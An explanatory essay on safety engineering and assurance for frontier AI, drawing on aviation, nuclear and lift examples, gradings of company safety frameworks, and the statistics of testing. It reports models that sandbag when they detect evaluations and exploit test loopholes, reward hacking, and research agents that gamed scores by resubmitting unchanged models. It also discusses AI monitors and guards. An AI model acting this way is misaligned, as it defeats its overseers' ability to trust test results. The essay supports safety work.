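# Engineering and assurance for the risks of highly capable AI: what would count as progress

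## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Safety engineering means designing a system so that its hazards disappear, become less likely or do less harm. Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is as safe as its makers claim. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have practised both for decades. Highly capable AI is a newer candidate for both, and the harms it could cause are large. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into malicious use, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack; malfunctions, which range from unreliable answers to AI systems operating outside anyone's control; and systemic effects, such as upheaval in the labour market.

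The strongest version of the complaint from some researchers and safety engineers is that concrete work on the risks of highly capable AI lags behind conceptual discussion, and that the older assurance disciplines could supply part of what is missing. Concrete work here means testing, safety engineering and threat assessment. Threat assessment means working out who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps, and how much an AI system changes their chances of causing it.

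### Fact, need and transfer

The complaint combines a factual claim, a claim about what the field needs, and a claim about what carries over from other industries. People can and do accept any one of these while rejecting the others.

*We have no science of safe AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, states the factual claim bluntly: other safety-critical industries have an established science to guide risk management, and AI has none. Bengio and colleagues are more measured, writing that mature industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Counting three things would help settle the matter: the threats researchers have assessed by experiment, the tests with a known error, and the safety arguments an outsider can check.

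Even if the count is low, it doesn't follow that engineering is what the field needs most. Somebody has to describe a danger before anybody can test for it, and that work is done through discussion. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against the increasingly popular idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. It favors a simpler account, on which any research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By contrast, *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that mature industries do not begin operations whose safety they cannot guarantee at the required level of confidence, and that machine learning is not a mature industry. To meet that standard, developers would have to be willing not to start, as well as run more tests.

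Most of the interesting disagreement is over the claim about transfer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out the reasoning for borrowing one tool, the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting). The reasoning is that safety-critical industries have used safety cases, that techniques from those industries can carry over to the most capable AI, and that developers should therefore use safety cases for such AI. The paper adds that if none of the relevant technique carries over, the second premise doesn't support the conclusion, and a developer who adopts only the name has not borrowed the tool.

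*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists practices that might carry over to AI from older safety disciplines: structured hazard analysis, estimates of each risk's severity and probability, and continuous risk tracking. It also says auditors should examine a company's practices as well as its technical systems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from the assurance of critical systems rather than from AI, identify two obstacles. Engineers lack a detailed understanding of how a learned model works, and a general-purpose model has so many applications that its maker cannot know in advance where it will be used. They propose engineering the whole system around the model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that attention has wrongly shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". The Centre for Future Generations also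 starts from the generality of these models but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that traditional standards are inadequate and new ones should follow a model's capabilities rather than its specific uses. So people who agree that the engineering is underdeveloped can still disagree about whether the older disciplines will help.

There is also some doubt about safety science, the field these methods are borrowed from. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, describe the field as stagnating for lack of empirical progress. A method's long use in aviation or nuclear power is a reason to try it, but not proof that it worked there.

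### The vocabulary, on a lift

Picture a lift in an eight-storey block of flats. (The lift is an invented illustration, and so are its numbers.)

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a lift that can move while its door is open. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Two buildings with this same hazard can differ in risk if one lift carries residents all day and the other carries laundry twice a week.

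Safety engineers guard against a danger at several points. An interlock cuts power to a lift's motor unless the door is shut. If the car runs too fast, an emergency brake grips the rails, and a buffer at the bottom of the shaft cushions the impact if the brake fails to stop the car. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means several layers of protection arranged so that the failure of one does not cause the harm. Some risk remains, because contacts stick and brake pads wear. Someone must decide whether to accept this residual risk, or the residents will be accepting it without knowing.

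Even if all of this were in order, a resident would have no way to tell, which is why assurance is needed. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) separates three roles that a safety activity can play: improving safety directly, finding out how safe something is, and demonstrating safety to people who did not do the work. For the lift, these would be fitting the interlock, calculating how often it fails, and showing the results to the building's owner. One activity can fill more than one role. For example, trying to prove that a design meets its safety requirements may well reveal a fault in the design or an ambiguity in the requirements.

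Verification and validation sound alike but mean different things. Verification checks that engineers have built a system to its specification, while validation checks that the specification was the right one. Barry Boehm gave the usual short form in 1984 as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reproduces: "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification. Suppose the lift's specification requires that the motor never run while the car door is open. Testers try it a thousand times and it never does, so verification succeeds. But the specification omits the doors on the landings, and a child on the fifth floor can pull one open onto an empty shaft. More tests against the same specification would not reveal this, because the fault is in the specification itself.

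Easterbrook's *The difference between verification and validation* (2010) makes the related point that verification can show that software is high quality without ensuring that it is useful. This gap is more serious for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and that investigators have traced the failures to requirements that did not deal properly with the hazards. If the same holds for AI, a developer could test diligently against a written policy and still miss hazards that the policy does not properly address.

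### The terms for AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so which models count as frontier changes as models improve. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to train many of these models. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well.

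Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, as a programmer writes the lift's controller, and the score may capture only part of what the developer wants. Bengio and colleagues give the example, from an earlier stage of training, of a developer who optimises a model to predict the next word in a text but wants a product that gives accurate and helpful information. This is a validation problem in the sense above, and it arises before any testing.

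An evaluation tests a model's capability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do). The lift's motor may be able to drive the car into the roof of the shaft (a capability) even though the controller never sends it there. For a model, a capability evaluation might measure whether it can help someone break into a computer network. A propensity evaluation would measure whether it helps when asked, or breaks into networks unprompted. Bengio and colleagues judge current methods unreliable for measuring either. One reason they give is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can perform below their ability when tested. A lift does not behave differently when an inspector is riding in it, so methods developed for lifts and aircraft did not have to allow for this.

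A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output or checking who may use it. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards, usually in if-then form. For example, *if* a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a biological weapon, *then* the developer will add stronger security, tighter controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Someone needs to be responsible for it, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept it before release.

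Bloomfield and Rushby use "safety" in the classical sense, for harm that a system does to its surroundings, and "security" for harm that the surroundings do to the system. People who work on AI tend to use "safety" for a wide range of harms, so a lift engineer and an AI researcher can misunderstand each other without noticing at first.

### Why activity is not progress

A paper, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or a policy can exist without making any system safer or any judgement better founded. Every industry has this problem. Rae and Provan's *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019) distinguishes "safety work", the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. Injury prevention is extremely hard to measure, so people rely on evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan still accept that organisations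 may need safety work to make sense of an uncertain world and to persuade others that they are doing enough.

An assurance activity is dangerous when it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. Rae and Alexander call this probative blindness. One of their examples is the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. The manufacturer ran a CT scan on every battery, looking for stray debris and for wrinkles in the cell windings, and rejected fewer than one percent. In January 2013, one 787 had a battery fire on the ground and another made an emergency landing after a battery failed in flight. Investigators then found that the scanners' resolution was too coarse to show either debris or wrinkles. The formal safety assessment had put the chance of a cell venting with smoke below one in ten billion flight hours, but both incidents happened within the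 fleet's first 52,000 flight hours.

The people in that story did the safety work, and CT scanning is a good technique. This is why Rae and Alexander treat blindness as a property of a particular activity, done by particular people at a particular time. So we can infer little about the value of a particular use of a method from the method's name.

### The test for progress

The cases in the later sections therefore need to be judged by criteria that don't depend on the name. The questions below are this reference's own and don't come from a regulator or standards body, but the failures that Rae and Alexander collected show why each one is included.

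1. Does the work name the loss and the system it concerns?
2. Could its result have gone against the developer?
3. Can others check or repeat it?
4. Did it change a decision or a design?
5. Does it say how much risk or uncertainty remains?

An Australian home insulation scheme shows what goes wrong without an answer to the first question. Its early auditors were looking for fraud, so they mostly examined paperwork and inspected fewer than one percent of the installations. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010. The audits may have been adequate for detecting fraud, but the loss that mattered was the installers' deaths. The system needs naming as well, because a hazard depends on the surroundings. For example, a lift motor endangers passengers only once it is installed in a lift.

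The 787 scans fail the second question because the scanner could not show a defect. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig whose explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 killed 11 people, also failed it, although their test of the well's cement barrier was sound. If the pressure in the drill pipe rose again after they lowered it, the barrier was leaking. The pressure did rise, but the crew decided that pressure in the surrounding pipe must be squeezing the drill pipe, and carried on until a variant of the test gave a reading they could call a pass. A test can produce a result its owner has to accept as a failure only if the owner has decided beforehand what counts as one.

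NASA's handling of foam that broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank shows how a safety check can go wrong and how uncertainty can be lost as findings are passed on. Slides for one flight review described the tank as safe to fly, and a report with them gave a 99 percent probability that no foam would come off a particular area. The calculation left out several known losses and treated flights with no record as flights with no loss. A review after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 estimated a 10 percent chance of losing foam from the ramp in question. During Columbia's last flight, the engineers who analysed the foam strike were unsure of their findings. Less of that doubt came through as the analysis passed up to the mission's managers, who took the findings as confirmation that the damage was insignificant.

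The last laboratory test of the Deepwater Horizon's cement finished after the crew had already used the cement, so the result could not affect the decision to use it.

Early conceptual work tends to do poorly by this yardstick. A paper that first describes a hazard may make every later test possible without changing any decision for years. A "no" therefore means that the work has not yet shown progress of this kind, not that it was worthless. The questions are not weighted or combined into a score.

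Here is the test applied to the lift. The owner wants to know whether the emergency brake will stop a falling car. An engineer loads the car with sandbags to a quarter above its rated load, lets it overspeed, and measures how far it travels before it stops, having written down beforehand that anything over one metre is a failure. The loss is a fall with passengers inside, and the system is this car on these rails. The car takes 1.3 metres to stop, so the result goes against the owner. The engineer has recorded the load, the speed and the method of measurement, which means that a rival firm could repeat the trial next week. The owner keeps the lift shut and replaces the brake pads. (A clean pass would have counted too, provided that a failure would have kept the lift shut.)

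With new pads, the car stops within the limit ten times out of ten. If a brake fails with probability *p* on each drop, independently of the other drops, its chance of passing *n* drops in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a brake that failed one time in four would still pass all ten about 6 percent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand, at 95 percent confidence, takes roughly 3,000 drops without a failure. An honest tester would report this statistical limit along with the ten passes, and would state that nobody tested the brake with oil on the rails.

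## Does practice lag behind discussion? Evidence on both sides

The complaint that engineering lags behind discussion rests on three premises: the risks are serious enough to need engineering, little of the required engineering exists, and the shortfall is avoidable. Someone who accepts the first two but rejects the third will conclude that the field is young and doing what it can. Most of the published evidence bears on the second premise, but much of it concerns documents, so it is less direct than its percentages make it seem.

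### Ten years of asking for something more concrete

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They thought people could discuss AI accidents more precisely without extreme scenarios about superintelligence. They described five problems that researchers could study on existing systems, and suggested experiments for each. One was reward hacking, in which a system exploits the measure of success instead of doing what people wanted. Their running example was a cleaning robot, which might disable its own vision if it were rewarded for seeing no mess.

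Researchers took up the list unevenly. Reward hacking now has public benchmarks. Scalable oversight, also on the list, is the problem of supervising a system on work that is impractical for people to check closely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) still count it among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

Steinhardt returned to the subject in a 2022 series of blog posts, "More Is Different for AI". He contrasted an engineering approach, based on problems that current systems have or are starting to have, with a philosophy approach, based on reasoning about the limit of very capable systems, often through thought experiments. He thought that machine learning researchers underrated the philosophy approach, and that its followers underrated how far findings on current systems apply to more capable ones. One of his thought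 experiments concerned a model that behaves well in training because it has inferred that it is in training. By 2026, models often distinguished tests from real use, which is part of what he described.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" (2022) urged researchers to borrow from hazard analysis and systems safety, and offered a sheet of questions about risk that they could answer and append to their papers. Since then, the most visible attempt at systematic risk analysis has come from companies' policies rather than from research papers. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, recounts the history of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR proposed them in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy, and four more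 joined them later.

### How serious the risks are

The companies' conduct supports the first premise. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working exploits for them, and some runs cost less than $50.

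The premise is harder to establish for the largest harms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts the risks into five areas and says that three have already caused considerable real harm: crime and misuse, information integrity, and critical systems. It describes the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as insufficiently understood. An engineer can design a safeguard against a known kind of cyberattack, but would struggle to know what to build against a loss of control whose trigger nobody can specify.

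Engineering too early also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. So the first premise looks secure for misuse and cyberattacks. For loss of control, whether it holds depends on how much weight someone gives to a severe harm when it is unclear how that harm would come about.

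### What the gradings found

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management, graded twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion asks whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, which it could express as a scenario, a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

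The graders gave 0 percent where a framework did not mention the matter, 25 percent for a partial treatment with few details, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. They scored wording such as "we may consider" lower than "we will". One researcher scored risk governance, another scored everything else, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

Overall scores ran from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. The peer ceiling in the table below is the score a company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best provision that any of the twelve had written.

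| What Stelling and colleagues graded | Best company | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

None of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent for a process to discover kinds of risk not already on its list, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Within risk treatment, they were weakest on measures against loss of control, for which they mostly described research they intended to do. They did better on saying how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten scoring at least 50 percent.

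METR's comparison of the same companies' policies looks more favorable because it records whether an element is present, while Stelling and colleagues grade how firmly and specifically each company has committed itself. Of nine common elements, METR finds three in every policy: safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a plan for updates. All twelve companies therefore count as having "accountability", although seven of them score zero on internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' grading.

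METR's tally also shows that nine policies set conditions for halting deployment, but only seven include an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. That intention matters because a commitment to halt has little effect if the tests can miss the dangerous capability that should trigger it. Naver's and xAI's policies set halting conditions but do not include the intention, a gap that a single score would hide.

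None of this measures engineering directly. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an earlier release of SaferAI's scores under a headline about practices, but the graders read only what companies had written. A company with good private practices but a thin document would score badly, and a company with a good document might not follow it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (a public account of a model and its test results) after committing to share its evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good the process behind it was. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

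The scores are also dated. They apply to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with a substantially different version in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The Future of Life Institute's grades of July 2026 are more recent and cover more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. They gave no company's framework more than a B−. The risk assessment grades are more useful for the second premise, because they cover assessments that companies had actually carried out, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and trials of whether a model helps people do harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, and four companies failed.

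Outside testing finished late even at one of the better companies. In the survey that accompanied the grades, OpenAI said outside testers had finished only after it had deployed the model broadly inside the company, so their results could not affect that deployment.

These grades have limits. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

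Governments show a similar pattern. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

These assessments are not independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI is the second author of the framework study, led a chapter for Bengio and colleagues, and contributed to the World Internet Conference's work. Yi Zeng, one of the Future of Life Institute's seven experts, co-led that work. The overlap is no sign of bad faith, since people who know the subject tend to work on several such projects.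 But if SaferAI chose the wrong criteria, more than one of these assessments is skewed in the same direction.

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become harder to test models reliably before release, because models recognise evaluations and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. If so, the lag in evidence that safeguards work could widen even while testers do more work each year.

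### Counting safety staff

The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on each team focused primarily on AI safety research. It told them to count each person once and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Five companies returned the survey. Z.ai reported "10+" people on a team that it said works on product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or lines of research but didn't say how many people worked on them.

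That leaves no basis for comparing safety staff between companies, or with the staff who make models more capable. Even complete answers would have needed careful interpretation, because two honest companies could count the same job differently. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests is both safety work and product work.

### An experiment that counts against the complaint

Concrete empirical work has grown. A good example is the study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic researchers and a collaborator at Berkeley published in August 2026. Two of the tools it used date only from 2025: MASK, a public benchmark for deception, and Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour.

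Chen and colleagues asked whether AI agents could do a piece of alignment research, meaning work on getting models to behave as their developers intend. They chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks:

- deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief) and concealing uncertainty
- hallucination, social bias and privacy violation
- jailbreaks and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material that the model processes)
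- power seeking and reward hacking

For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each time, an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to read.

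The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In a hypothetical example, a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on one of two benchmarks and none on the other, the ordinary average is 45 percent but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not win by fixing one test and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

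On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and Petri's audits were consistent with this in almost every comparison. These results mitigate the failures but do not solve them. In side experiments on sycophancy, the full set-up closed between 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

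The comparison with people needs more caution. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see a score and try again, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude more modestly that people can choose the benchmarks, agents can find many promising methods, and people can then refine them. This arrangement also saves money, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers earned $150.

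The study does well on the first three questions of the test for progress. It names the behaviours and the models, its result could have been negative, and the team published its code and benchmarks. The team also acknowledges that the benchmarks are proxies for behaviour in real use (whether safety benchmarks measure safety at all is a separate dispute) and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

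It is weakest on whether it changed a decision. Its closest evidence is a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that early version scored 65 percent on Petri's audit of the ten failures, while the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Anthropic still used its ordinary process to produce the model it released.

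The study is evidence against the second premise, because it shows that practice can advance quickly once a failure has a definition and a test. The first objection below is about whether practice advances at all on other failures.

### Two objections to the complaint

One objection is that conceptual work has to come first, because nobody can test for an undefined hazard. Chen and colleagues provide the best support for this, perhaps unintentionally. They list unknown or rare failures first among the ways their approach could fail, because the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark. On this view, the 2016 description of reward hacking was an early stage of the engineering, even though it could look like mere discussion.

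One reply is that this argument supports conceptual work without showing that practice keeps up with discussion. Many hazards have already been described, yet companies still score poorly on their safeguards against them. Looking for undescribed hazards can also be engineering. Safety engineers have established methods for it, and SaferAI's criteria require only that a company have some such process, such as testers who probe a model without a fixed list of harms. Almost none of the twelve frameworks describes one. If discussion has to come first, we would expect the people who rely on it to organise it better.

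The second objection, which targets the third premise, is that the lag comes from immature science rather than neglect. This objection has considerable merit. Aviation learned from decades of accidents, but some harms from AI might be irreversible the first time they occur. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they call their criteria aspirational. Microsoft cites the early state of risk assessment as a reason for using qualitative thresholds. Cohere leaves autonomous AI out of its framework because, it says, studies of that risk lack mature methods.

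The table above helps show that the field's immaturity is a fair explanation for missing numbers but a poor one for missing auditors. In risk analysis, even an imaginary company with everyone's best provisions would score only 39 percent, which is what one would expect if nobody yet knows how to do it well. In governance, the same company would score 75 percent, while the median is 20 percent. Appointing an executive to be responsible for risk takes no new science, yet eight of the twelve companies scored zero for it.

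Competition may explain more of the shortfall. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI, Anthropic justified rewriting that policy mainly by citing a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. If Anthropic's reasoning is right, the industry could avoid some of the shortfall, but a single company could do so only by falling behind its competitors. The third premise should therefore specify who could avoid the shortfall, and the complaint is stronger against the industry and its regulators than against one firm.

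### What counting research cannot settle

Neither the grades nor the survey includes a count of the experiments, tests and safety arguments that would bear most directly on the second premise. A count of research would also depend on how AI safety is defined. Under the broad account in *What Is AI Safety?*, even a purely conceptual paper can count. Counting only safety engineering would give a much smaller total for the same body of work.

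The number of papers is also becoming a worse guide to progress. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study wrote 1,601 short papers, each with an abstract and at least five references. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a paper from 2023. Monitoring also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in most of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model so that noise might raise its score. An index of publications would have shown a boom in safety research that week, but the evidence that the models had improved came from the unseen benchmark and the audits, not from the number of papers.

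## Aircraft flight control: a full assurance process and the limits of testing

AI companies' safety frameworks contain almost nothing on how to discover new kinds of hazard. Civil aviation has a set process for this, along with other steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby reduce to eight and illustrate with an autopilot. Comparing a frontier model with the autopilot step by step makes it easier to see which parts of assurance AI lacks. Aviation's long struggle with very low failure rates also shows how little anybody can establish by testing alone.

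### Eight steps for an autopilot

1. Engineers describe the *environment*, meaning everything the autopilot interacts with: the aeroplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each of them fails, and the trained pilots.
2. They write *system requirements*, which state what the autopilot must achieve but not how. In altitude-hold mode, for example, it must keep the aeroplane within a certain range of the chosen altitude.
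3. In *hazard analysis*, they look for circumstances in which the autopilot and its environment could together cause harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody commanded it.
4. They write *safety requirements*, which constrain the system requirements and set acceptable failure rates. The worst failures should be so rare that nobody expects one in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of that type, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
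5. In *requirements validation*, they check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A fix can bring hazards of its own. For example, a fire suppression system in the electronics bay can itself fail, so the engineers go round again until the requirements settle.
6. They write a *specification* of how the autopilot will work. If they notice a new hazard while writing it, they pass it back to the systems engineers, who may reopen step 5.
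7. They *implement* the specification and *verify* that the result satisfies the safety requirements. How independent the verifiers must be from the developers depends on how critical the system is.
8. They assemble an *assurance case* (a more general name for a safety case), which argues that the earlier steps were sufficient. Somebody then uses it to decide whether the aircraft may enter service. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a strict form that they call Assurance 2.0.

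### Two crashes with software that met its specification

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no modern aircraft accident has come from step 7. This is surprising because the methods of verification are elementary. Engineers review the code, analyse it with software tools and test it, with very little mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it. They trace the accidents to step 5, sometimes with underlying causes in steps 1 to 4 or in the wider organisation.

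Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft carried flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the wing appeared to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

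Like the lift whose specification omitted the landing doors, MCAS met a specification that had missed a hazard. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the failure was that nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in one angle sensor. The process covers how often a sensor fails in step 1, an uncommanded push on the nose in step 3, and the rule against single faults in step 4. Somebody should have put these together in step 5.

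Bloomfield and Rushby give no count of accidents to support their general claim. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that verification matters less than the other steps. Aviation's verification may have such a good record because the industry spends so much on it, and AI developers have no comparable record.

### The same steps for a frontier model

| Step | What exists for a frontier model |
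|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Mostly unknown at release, because customers decide where to use the model |
| 2. System requirements | General statements of how the developer wants the model to behave |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Lists of a few severe dangers, with hardly any process for finding others |
| 4. Safety requirements | Capability thresholds tied to safeguards, but little on how much risk is tolerable |
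| 5. Requirements validation | No settled way to check that the thresholds and safeguards cover the hazards |
| 6. Specification | None that describes how the model produces its answers |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Evaluations, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave |
| 8. Assurance case | No established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept the residual risk |

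Bloomfield and Rushby identify two obstacles, which affect different steps. Engineers understand learned models too poorly to carry out steps 6 and 7, so they have to test the models from the outside, which gives very low confidence. Nobody knows in advance how people will use a general-purpose model, which makes steps 1 to 5 harder. The US Federal Aviation Administration avoids this second obstacle by certifying only aircraft, engines and propellers. It considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

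This suggests dividing the work. A company that builds a medical assistant on top of a frontier model knows who will use it and what could go wrong, so it can do steps 1 to 5. Bloomfield and Rushby think the model's developer should ask which general claims about the model would be most useful to such companies. The division works less well when the public uses a model directly for any purpose, because there is no second company to do the analysis.

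### Bounding events and guards

To make up for the missing environment, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend choosing representative applications and taking each through the steps, particularly hazard analysis and the two steps after it. In 2024 they objected that the companies, in their commitments, went straight to hostile users and catastrophic outcomes without explaining how they chose those cases. Everyday uses also deserve analysis, because a minor harm can become intolerable when a model repeats it at vast scale.

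Nuclear engineers have another way to handle an endless variety of circumstances. They define the largest credible tsunami, which they call a design basis event, and design the plant to withstand it, rather than analysing every possible flood. They assume the plant will then withstand smaller tsunamis.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may be hard to list enough such events for AI. A possible reason is that software usually fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A sea wall that stops a ten-metre wave will stop a five-metre one, but a model that resists an elaborate jailbreak may still fail against a simple one, so surviving the "worst case" is weaker evidence for a model than for a sea wall.

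The most promising remedy is the guard, a simple component that checks the behaviour of a complicated one while it runs and keeps it within a safe region. Nobody needs a detailed model of a reactor's core to shut the reactor down when pressure, temperature or flow leaves its permitted range. The guard has to be simple enough for engineers to assure it strongly, so the arrangement makes sense when checking a result is easier than producing it. An AI agent that pays invoices could have a guard that blocks any payment over $500, whatever the agent's reasons for making it. (The agent and the limit are invented.)

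A simple check that separates a harmless answer about virology from a dangerous one is much harder to write. If a developer uses a second AI model as the check, that model is also a component that nobody fully understands, and it may have the same weaknesses as the first. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately built programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others, and one program's failure suggests that the input is hard. Suppose that a model and its filter each fail on one request in a thousand. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one request in a million. If the filter fails on a tenth of the requests that defeat the model, both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

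### How much a clean record proves

Civil aviation's best-known target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. This target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just meets it would have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft may carry many such systems.

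The sum for the lift's brake applies here too. If each of *n* independent tests fails with probability *p*, a clean record has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 300 tests produce no failures, they support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut that to about 34 years.

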